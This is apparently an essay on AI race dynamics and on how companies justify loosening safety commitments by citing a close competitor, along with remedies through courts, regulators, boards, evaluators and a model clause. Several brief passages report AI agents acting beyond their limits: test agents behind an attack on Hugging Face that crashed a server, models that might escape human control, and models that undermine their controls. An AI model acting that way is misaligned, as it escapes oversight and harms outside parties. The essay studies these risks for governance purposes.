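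Competition may also favour developers who ignore safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they may reach superintelligence first, because ignoring safety is faster and easier. A careful company that refused to loosen its commitments would then leave the most important decisions to the people least fit to make them.

### When dropping the commitment lowers the risk

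Whether this argument works depends on four numbers. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if Calder leads and keeps its commitment, *b* the risk if Calder leads without it, and *c* the risk if Vantry leads. Let *q* be the chance that keeping the commitment hands Vantry the lead. If Calder keeps it, the risk is

(1 − q)a + qc

If dropping it makes Calder's lead secure, the risk is simply *b*. So dropping the commitment lowers the risk only when

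q > (b − a)/(c − a)

The top of the fraction is the safety Calder gives up, and the bottom is how much worse things get if Vantry leads instead of a careful Calder. With invented values of 2, 5 and 10 per cent for *a*, *b* and *c*, *q* must exceed 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. The result is very sensitive to *c*:

| Risk if Vantry leads | Dropping lowers risk if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 37.5% |
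| 6% | 75% |
| 5% or less | never |

The last row requires Vantry to be more dangerous than Calder would be without its commitment, not just more dangerous than Calder is today. That may well be false if Calder cuts its tests to 30 days while Vantry keeps testing for 60.

Calder's board knows less about *c* than about *a* or *b*, since it can inspect its own safeguards but not Vantry's. It can estimate *q* better, because *q* depends largely on how long the commitment takes compared with the gap. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which studies rules for slowing a leading lab, assumes that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped altogether. On that assumption, *q* for a six-week delay is very small between countries, though it could be large between two companies only weeks apart.

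### What the rival does next

So far Vantry has carried on exactly as before. At *q* = 50 per cent, keeping the commitment gives a risk of 6 per cent (half of 2 plus half of 10), and dropping it seems to give 5. But Vantry's managers will hear that Calder has cut its tests. Suppose they cut theirs too, still take the lead a quarter of the time, and raise the risk from a Vantry lead to 14 per cent. Dropping the commitment then gives

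0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 14% = 7.25%

which is worse than keeping it. Calder would now need a *q* above about 66 per cent. Even if Vantry left its own tests alone, its remaining one-in-four chance of leading would bring the risk to 6.25 per cent.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own chance of a setback. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, but the evidence was weaker, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions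 of the analysis. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference. The researchers had not predicted these patterns, and the results did not support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. The participants were also playing a short game, so the findings may not apply to people running companies.

Vantry's board can make the same calculation about Calder. Each company knows more about its own precautions than about its rival's, so both may conclude that the other poses the 10 per cent risk. At most one of them can be right about which is more dangerous. If each actually poses a 2 per cent risk with its commitment and a 5 per cent risk without it, this reasoning leads both to drop their commitments, and the public's risk rises from 2 to 5 per cent whichever company leads.

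*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma model behind the usual case for racing, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* suggests that if a single project is dangerous enough, the situation looks more like a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. A credible promise from Vantry would change Calder's best choice in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

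Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when each picture applies. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. The chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the more capable firm gets further ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain a shared slow pace. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slowed until its rival caught up, and then resumed racing, would earn about 1.5 per cent less than one that never slowed.

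An executive who says that AI is extremely dangerous and that rivals will race anyway needs to explain why those rivals would ignore a danger to themselves. One possible answer is that a real rival may think the danger is small, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which both know how great it is.

Slowing down alone may reduce the risk of catastrophe even if rivals continue. *Who Can Say No?* argues that the world would be no safer if one company paused. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a different result by modelling three equally matched labs that each put half of their computing power into making AI more capable. Gan sets the risk of catastrophe in this race at 75 per cent, a figure from an AI Futures Project scenario. In the model, if one lab almost stops this research, its rivals cut their share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk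 falls to 57 per cent. A rule that bound all three labs to the same limit would reduce it to 6 per cent.

Restraint by one lab therefore achieves about 27 per cent of the benefit of a common rule. The percentages are illustrative, and the rivals' response depends on how much they stand to win. If leading were worth less relative to the rest of a lab's business, rivals would speed up in response to a small slowdown. The labs in Gan's model are also equally careful, so it cannot show what happens when a reckless one takes the lead.

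### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest mathematical models of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

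A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own level of safety. They imagine teams reaching it in small steps, each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others.

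When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose two teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and one leads by 0.3. The weaker team abandons all precautions to raise its score, so the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.3 without losing, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 90 per cent. A closer competitor therefore makes disaster more likely, even though the leader still wins.

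The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, μ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| no capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team in that position knows that cutting corners would make its own AI more dangerous, but not whether doing so would win the race. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When all teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams that are close will also take big risks, which makes full knowledge the most dangerous case in the first column. In the second column, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, it is safer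 for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

### Whether to publish the gap

If knowledge of a rival's capability raises the danger, publishing estimates of the gap could do harm. But the result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, the odds that one state beats another are e^(m × d), where *d* is its advantage in performance, *m* measures how decisive the race is, and *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. At *m* = 0, each state is equally likely to win. As *m* grows, smaller and smaller advantages are enough to decide the race.

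Publishing capabilities now leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. For the hostile rivals in the main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At that level, a state equal to its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 per cent by giving up a tenth of full safety. At lower values of *m*, where the race is less decisive, publication makes everyone safer.

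Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile gap, and suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet Union demonstrated its progress by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the Americans, who were close behind, hurried and launched their own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer only one historical case for each combination of gap and secrecy, so the cases illustrate their model but barely test it. They also report that in the related model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a wider gap lowers the danger between moderate rivals but raises it between bitter ones.

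Fudenberg and Koh find another reason for openness. The firms in their model can watch each other and respond, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. Suppose two firms have agreed to advance at half speed, in step with safety research, but each can hide its progress for six months. A firm that secretly went at full speed would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the other noticed. The longer firms can hide their progress, the more tempting it is to cheat, and the harder it is to maintain a shared slow pace.

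The AI companies already know roughly how close they are, because they can test each other's products on the day of release. Keeping estimates of the gap between released models secret would mostly leave boards and governments dependent on what executives tell them, so publishing the estimates, with their margins of error, is probably safer. In a decisive race, an exaggerated claim that a rival is close can cause the same corner-cutting as a true one, and a published estimate lets others correct the exaggeration.

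Unreleased models are a harder case. An evaluator who announced that Vantry's secret model was a week behind Calder's might cause the panic that Armstrong and colleagues describe. The evaluator could instead report whether each company was keeping to an agreed pace, without saying who was ahead. That would expose cheating, which the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to know about, and would give neither company a reason for a final rush.

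### How standards ratchet downward

A company can also weaken its safeguards without falling behind, by measuring itself against its rivals. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that existed in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk compared with competitors' models.

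If anyone can download an unprotected model that gives dangerous instructions, Calder may protect few people by making its own model refuse. Williams and colleagues point out that this reasoning holds for misuse only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. It fails for many accidents. If a widely used chatbot gives some of its users harmful medical advice, a second, equally popular chatbot that does so at the same rate doubles the number of people harmed. The reasoning also fails when each of two models has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, because the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 per cent.

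A reader of *marginal risk is bs* described a case in which one more developer really does add little risk. Three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building a superintelligence, and the first one built has only a 10 per cent chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 89.3 per cent with three developers and 86.4 per cent with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. A company's argument that it adds little risk is therefore most convincing when the risk is already intolerable.

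When two companies use each other as the baseline, their safeguards can weaken step by step. Suppose Calder's and Vantry's safeguards each stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and each company has promised to keep its safeguards "comparable" to the other's. If three points lower still counts as comparable, Calder can go down to 92, Vantry to 89 and Calder to 86. After ten such moves, Vantry is at 65 and lets through seven times as many dangerous requests as it did at the start, although neither company was ever more than three points below the other. Williams and colleagues call this gradual decline a "boiling frog" dynamic. Safeguards can also fall suddenly in a "race to the bottom", in which one careless company gives all the others a reason to lower theirs at once.

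OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's would prevent a gradual weakening, because the company with the weaker safeguards would not meet the condition and so could not use it to justify lowering them further. The condition would not by itself prevent a sudden weakening, since a company could cut its safeguards sharply and still be slightly more protective than a very careless rival.

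The wording also relies on each company judging the other correctly. Suppose each underestimates the other's safeguards by five points and settles one point above its estimate. Calder drops from 95 to 91, Vantry then drops to 87, and Calder drops again to 83, while each sincerely believes it is the more careful company. Companies are likely to underestimate each other because they keep some safeguards secret and an outsider cannot always detect the rest from a model's behaviour.

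A baseline that doesn't move prevents both versions. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, similarly distinguishes standards set at a fixed point in time from marginal risk. A company that wanted to rule out the ratchet could write:

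> We compare each model with the tools that were available to the public on 1 January 2023. Another developer's release does not change the safeguards we require.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a rule much like this. It excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, on the ground that a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The policy also had an exception for an extreme emergency. Google DeepMind moved partway in the same direction in September 2025, when it deleted the sentence saying that its adoption of safeguards might depend on other companies. It still allows itself weaker security for a model no more capable than public ones.

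A drawback of a fixed baseline is that a company may have to keep guarding information that anyone can now get elsewhere. The company could make a narrow exception for an ability that outside testers have confirmed in a model anyone can download, and keep its other safeguards unchanged.

### The harm in an unkept promise

Strict wording is useless if the company will not follow it, and a promise the company does not intend to keep also does harm. Legislators may delay writing a rule, and researchers may choose an employer, because they are counting on a pause that would never come. This was partly why GovAI preferred that Anthropic drop its pledge openly. If Calder's directors already know they would abandon the 90 days under pressure, they should say so while others still have time to respond.

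Breaking a promise does harm as well, and the inequality leaves this out. Let *d* be the risk that a broken promise adds, for example by making a later agreement between the companies less likely. Dropping the commitment then lowers the risk only when

q > (b + d − a)/(c − a)

With the original values and a *d* of one percentage point, the threshold rises from 37.5 to 50 per cent.

In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, each firm holds back only because it expects the other to. If Calder dropped its last promise when Vantry came close, Vantry has little reason to expect Calder to keep the next one. So *d* is largest when an agreement is within reach, and close to zero if Vantry would never agree to anything.

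Dropping the commitment would also put Calder itself at risk. Williams and colleagues expect that a company that weakens its safeguards because a rival did could lose public trust and find it harder to defend itself in court. It could hardly argue that a risk was unforeseeable when it had already recognised that risk and guarded against it, and its rival's conduct would not necessarily excuse it. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who falls ill after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. No single mine's precautions could have prevented the illness, yet courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

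A kept promise may also lead other companies to make similar ones, but this takes time. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. If Vantry is two months behind, Calder cannot count on its example spreading before the race is over. It would have to ask Vantry directly to keep the same test period, and Vantry's answer would depend partly on whether Calder had kept its earlier promises.

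## What would discipline these claims

In most of the AI cases, the executives who said a competitor was close also decided, or helped decide, whether that justified changing the commitment. Courts, regulators, independent directors and outside evaluators can each take some of that decision away from them. All have had a chance to do so since 2024, with mixed results.

### Courts

A court can make a company hand over its private records, and sometimes this is a lawsuit's most useful effect. The insulin researchers' notebooks and Brockman's journal became public this way.

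*Musk v. Altman* did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May and stopped at the first question on the verdict form, finding that Musk had brought his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on the argument OpenAI's lawyers made at the trial that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026).

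Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and he sued in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he was too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company was created in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

Time limits on lawsuits work poorly against mission drift, because drift is gradual. Someone who sues over the first small step can show little harm, but waiting for the steps to add up may mean missing the deadline. Musk had also tried to stop the later restructuring before it happened, arguing that the attorneys general had not approved it. The court refused to block it, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a filing.

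Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because the verdict set a precedent "to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal, and no appeals court appears to have ruled. If he won, the most likely result would be another trial.

Most people could not have brought Musk's case against OpenAI. American law leaves the enforcement of a charity's purpose mainly to state attorneys general, because the beneficiaries are the public and otherwise anyone could sue over any decision. California also allows suits by a charity's directors and officers, by people with a contractual or property interest in its assets, and by anyone the attorney general authorises. Donors usually have no say over a gift once they have made it, unless they attached conditions, so OpenAI's lawyers argued that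 Musk had attached none.

The rules for public benefit corporations are narrower still. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. They must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing in November made such a suit far easier to bring, but investors with $2 million in an AI company will seldom sue to slow it down.

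### The attorneys general and OpenAI's safety committee

An attorney general does not have this standing problem and can negotiate terms before a change takes effect. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He had this leverage because a charity controlled OpenAI, and he could not have demanded the same terms from Google or Anthropic, which no charity controls.

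The agreements gave the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee acted. The committee may have resisted a deadline set by a competitor's launch, or it may have waited for a late test result.

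The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee, which has the power to stop a model but can use it only on problems it has heard about.

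The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time. The members probably depend on the company's managers for most of what they know, so having several people decide offers less protection. Suppose each of two directors would accept a false urgency claim 30 per cent of the time. If they judge independently and both must agree, a false claim gets through 9 per cent of the time. If both rely on the same misleading briefing, the figure could stay close to 30 per cent.

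On 9 September, ahead of a late-October deadline, OpenAI chose Paul Christiano as the second director who sits only on the board of its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The foundation also put him on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He still advises CAISI, the government's testing centre, where he will stay out of model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI.

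The appointment does more to strengthen the committee than to separate the boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements, reports that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Two of the nine, the bank chiefs David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July as OpenAI considered listing its shares in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

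Bonta's office is investigating the Hugging Face attack. The office could also go to court over the agreement, but it would need evidence of what directors knew and considered, and almost none of that evidence is public.

### Laws on changing a safety framework

Three sets of rules now cover companies that rewrite their safety frameworks: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The main provisions are these:

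| Rules | What a company must do when it changes its framework | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code | record what changed and why, and send the full text to the EU's AI Office within five working days | none in the code itself; under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

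The American laws apply to the largest developers. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

These rules allow a company to loosen its framework if it gives a reason, and a claim that a competitor is close counts as one. SB 53 sets no standard of evidence for that reason. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of a company's own models and how it manages them. But if Calder published a false estimate of Vantry's progress, its lawyers could argue that the statement was about Vantry's models, so the prohibition did not apply. Legislators could fix this by requiring a company that cites a competitor in its justification to name the competitor, state how close it is and by what measure, and include the evidence.

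The penalties are also uneven. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. The largest European fine it could face would be $900 million, enough to affect a decision.

A company can also avoid a duty by reading its definitions narrowly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how this may already have happened with the separate European duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is uncertain. Under SB 53, much depends on which changes a company considers "material". It could loosen its framework in steps that each look minor, and it would usually be the first to judge whether they really are.

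### OpenAI's two frameworks

SB 53 also requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, which gives the company a reason to promise less. The coalition Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of doing so. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the California law and the EU code. The coalition calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework.

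The texts largely support this. In the voluntary policy, OpenAI promises to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability. In the legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI must not deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but it doesn't promise to stop development. The voluntary policy also commits OpenAI to working with outside experts, while the framework says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from them. The framework applies mostly to models OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only for certain risks. The July attack came from a model OpenAI was still testing.

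OpenAI (2026) anticipated this criticism when it introduced the document, writing that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". This arrangement is reasonable, and Anthropic did something similar when it published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025. But it means that breaking OpenAI's strongest promises carries the weakest legal penalties.

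The narrower document, however, is stricter about competitors. It has no equivalent of the voluntary policy's escape clause, so if OpenAI used that clause, it would still have to comply with the legal framework, or amend it and publish its reasons within 30 days. One of the framework's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons also has a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI promised to review its voluntary policy at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated the text since April 2025. It had also meant to specify safeguards for critical capabilities before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, it designated its Astra model as critical for hacking before specifying those safeguards, and then improvised them. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the policy and slow its training in the meantime.

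Legislators could weaken the incentive to promise less by setting minimum content for frameworks, or by applying the same penalties to every safety policy a company publishes. The second option might lead companies to publish fewer policies, so a minimum is probably safer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal minimum that includes regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. It also proposes that federal law override state laws on the same safety functions, so a weaker federal law could remove California's rules.

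### What companies tell investors

Executives often have reason to describe a competitor as close to one audience and distant to another. A chief executive who wants to shorten tests will tell the board that the rival has nearly caught up, then tell investors that the company has a lasting lead. When a company prepares to list its shares, anyone can compare the two accounts.

American securities law makes it risky for a company to invent claims about its competitors when it addresses investors. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for material false statements in its registration statement, the document that describes the business, even if it did not intend to deceive. Its directors are liable too unless they investigated with reasonable care. A statute protects many forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits, but it does not cover initial public offerings. In *Omnicare* (2015)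 the Supreme Court also held that a sincere opinion can be misleading if the company omits important facts about its basis. A company that wrote "We believe our rivals are two months behind" could therefore be liable if its own tests indicated eight months and it did not disclose them.

These rules protect investors, so they are of limited use to everyone else. If a company loosens a safety commitment and its share price rises, shareholders have no loss to sue over. A company can also protect itself by warning that competition may lead it to change its safety policies at any time. Such a warning is honest, but it lets the company loosen a commitment without any specified condition being met. Regulators can still act when investors don't want to. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI lists, according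 to *OpenAI Report Card*, though their letter concerns conflicts of interest, not claims about competitors.

The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deceptive if the promise would have influenced consumers' choices. In October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards. A customer who chose a chatbot because its maker promised 90 days of testing would have a better complaint than one who had never heard of the promise.

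### Rules a company can set for itself

A board can act faster than a court or a regulator and can see evidence months before either would. Its rules are useful mainly because directors write them before they know which competitor will be close or how much money the company will need.

The most important rule is that managers who want to loosen a commitment must prove their case, so that the commitment stays in place if the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's 2024 clause worked this way, but the company rewrote the policy instead of using the clause. Any condition for loosening a commitment therefore needs a second rule that makes changing the condition at least as hard as meeting it.

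Publishing the evidence that a competitor is close lets outsiders find mistakes, and it creates a record they can later check against what happened. Companies will want to withhold secrets about their own models and how they learned about a rival's, but they could publish the estimate with its margin of error and show the rest to a reviewer.

Approval by people without equity in the company removes one motive for accepting a weak claim, but a test that covers only this equity is too narrow. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman holds more than $2 billion of stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also describes a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Suppliers gain when an AI company grows quickly, so a director whose wealth depends on them is hardly neutral about a delay, even if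 he owns no shares in the AI company.

An *expiry date* restores a loosened commitment in full after a fixed period unless the board votes again. When Google reportedly decided in late 2022 to accept more risk in its AI releases, it announced no date for returning to its earlier standard. With a 90-day limit, its managers would have had to show every three months that the emergency continued. Renewals can become routine, so each should require new evidence. The board should also compare its last forecast with what happened.

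Recording dissent takes little effort. The US Army's 1960 footnote on Soviet missiles did not change the estimate, but it recorded the argument that turned out to be right and who had made it. In a company, directors who know their objections will be published may be more willing to object, although some may prefer to avoid a public quarrel. A board can reduce that problem by collecting each director's probability estimate in writing before the chief executive speaks.

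Employees are often the first to know that a claim is false, but speaking up can be risky. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A sales analyst who knows that customers are not leaving for a rival would probably have to rely on other laws, such as those protecting people who report securities fraud.

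### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator with an employee's access can see what a company's managers know, and is in a better position than an employee to report it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for this access. Evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the events behind the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

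In September Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access" to OpenAI, following Anthropic's lead. A little over a week later OpenAI published principles for assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November it announced four partners, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

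Critics soon found that the assessors had less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If Apollo's team is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

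Apollo also complained in early December. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

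Apollo could complain because it had negotiated the right to explain its working conditions in public. This right is worth copying, since an evaluator that cannot describe what it was refused may seem to vouch for a check it never made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot as voluntary but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

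Even with full access, these evaluators would not be checking urgency claims. OpenAI asked them to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and nobody is assigned to check the basis for its managers' statements about Google. Independent reviews of risk reports offer a model for doing so. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. With similar access, a reviewer could read a memo about a competitor, ask for its sources and interview the people who wrote it.

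The reviewer still depends on the company, which chooses it and can decline to invite it back. This dependence has probably put only mild pressure on reviewers so far, because the risks they reviewed were fairly low and their conclusions mostly suited the companies. The pressure would be much greater if a finding could delay a product worth billions. A government office or an industry fund could appoint and pay the reviewers instead. Even then, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns, evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions.

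### Agreements between competitors

If Vantry promised to keep its tests at 60 days, Calder would have less to fear from keeping its own at 90. A mutual promise could remove the reason for the urgency claim altogether, but it might also break the law.

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering their benefits, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

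Agreements on how to test a model carry much less antitrust risk than agreements on how fast to build one, because courts weigh the benefits of common safety standards against any harm to competition. The companies that signed the White House Accord took the less risky option by agreeing to audits but not to limits on speed. For anything stronger, they could ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The letter would not stop a private lawsuit, so a lasting limit on speed probably needs an exemption from Congress.

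Calder could act alone, for example by publishing its test periods and inviting Vantry to do the same. Its lawyers would worry more about publicly offering to slow down if Vantry also did, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated some offers of this kind as invitations to collude. Two leading companies might indeed profit from a slower race, so an antitrust exemption should cover only stated safety measures, let a regulator see the companies' discussions, and expire.

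### A model clause

A company could put the workable parts of these remedies into one provision:

A company could discipline these claims by adopting rules that apply whenever it relaxes a safety commitment, whatever its reason. If the reason is a competitor, the company must show that a named competitor has matched its best model on a test chosen in advance and has weaker safeguards against the same danger. The company must also show that keeping the commitment would increase the risk to the public and that no smaller change would prevent this. If the evidence is unclear, the commitment stands. An independent reviewer must examine the evidence, and the company must publish its case, the reviewer's opinion and any director's dissent at least 14 days before the change. Only directors with no financial interest in the company, its suppliers, its customers or its competitors may vote on the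 change. The change expires after 90 days, and each renewal requires new evidence and a new vote. The company may amend these rules only through the same review, publication and voting procedure, and no amendment takes effect for 180 days.

Calder's chief executive could not have used this clause to cut testing from 90 days to 30. Vantry was still two months behind on the most favourable measure, so it had not matched Calder's best model. Even if it had, rule 3 would have pointed to a 60-day test first.

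Calder should include the clause in the framework it publishes under SB 53, so that California could penalise a breach. The clause would be harder to remove if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and harder still if removing it required the consent of the nonprofit or trust that oversees the company.

Rule 2 could fail if the danger comes from a model that a rival uses secretly and never releases. The company could let a government agency confirm that such a model exists, but then it would depend on the agency, which may have its own reasons to want a race. The chosen test may also stop distinguishing between good models within a year, and whoever replaces it could pick one that shows a smaller gap.

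The clause covers only commitments. OpenAI never promised to test each model for six months, so it could have shortened its tests without breaking any of these rules. A company that adopted the clause might respond by making fewer promises, unless the law required a minimum.

The people who apply the rules matter as much as the wording. Managers may give a reviewer too little access, as Apollo says happened at OpenAI, and directors with no financial interest may still owe their seats to the chief executive. In a real emergency, 14 days could be too long to wait. The company could allow an immediate change that lapses after 14 days unless the directors approve it, but a change made because of a false alarm would also last 14 days, which is long enough to release a model that nobody can withdraw.
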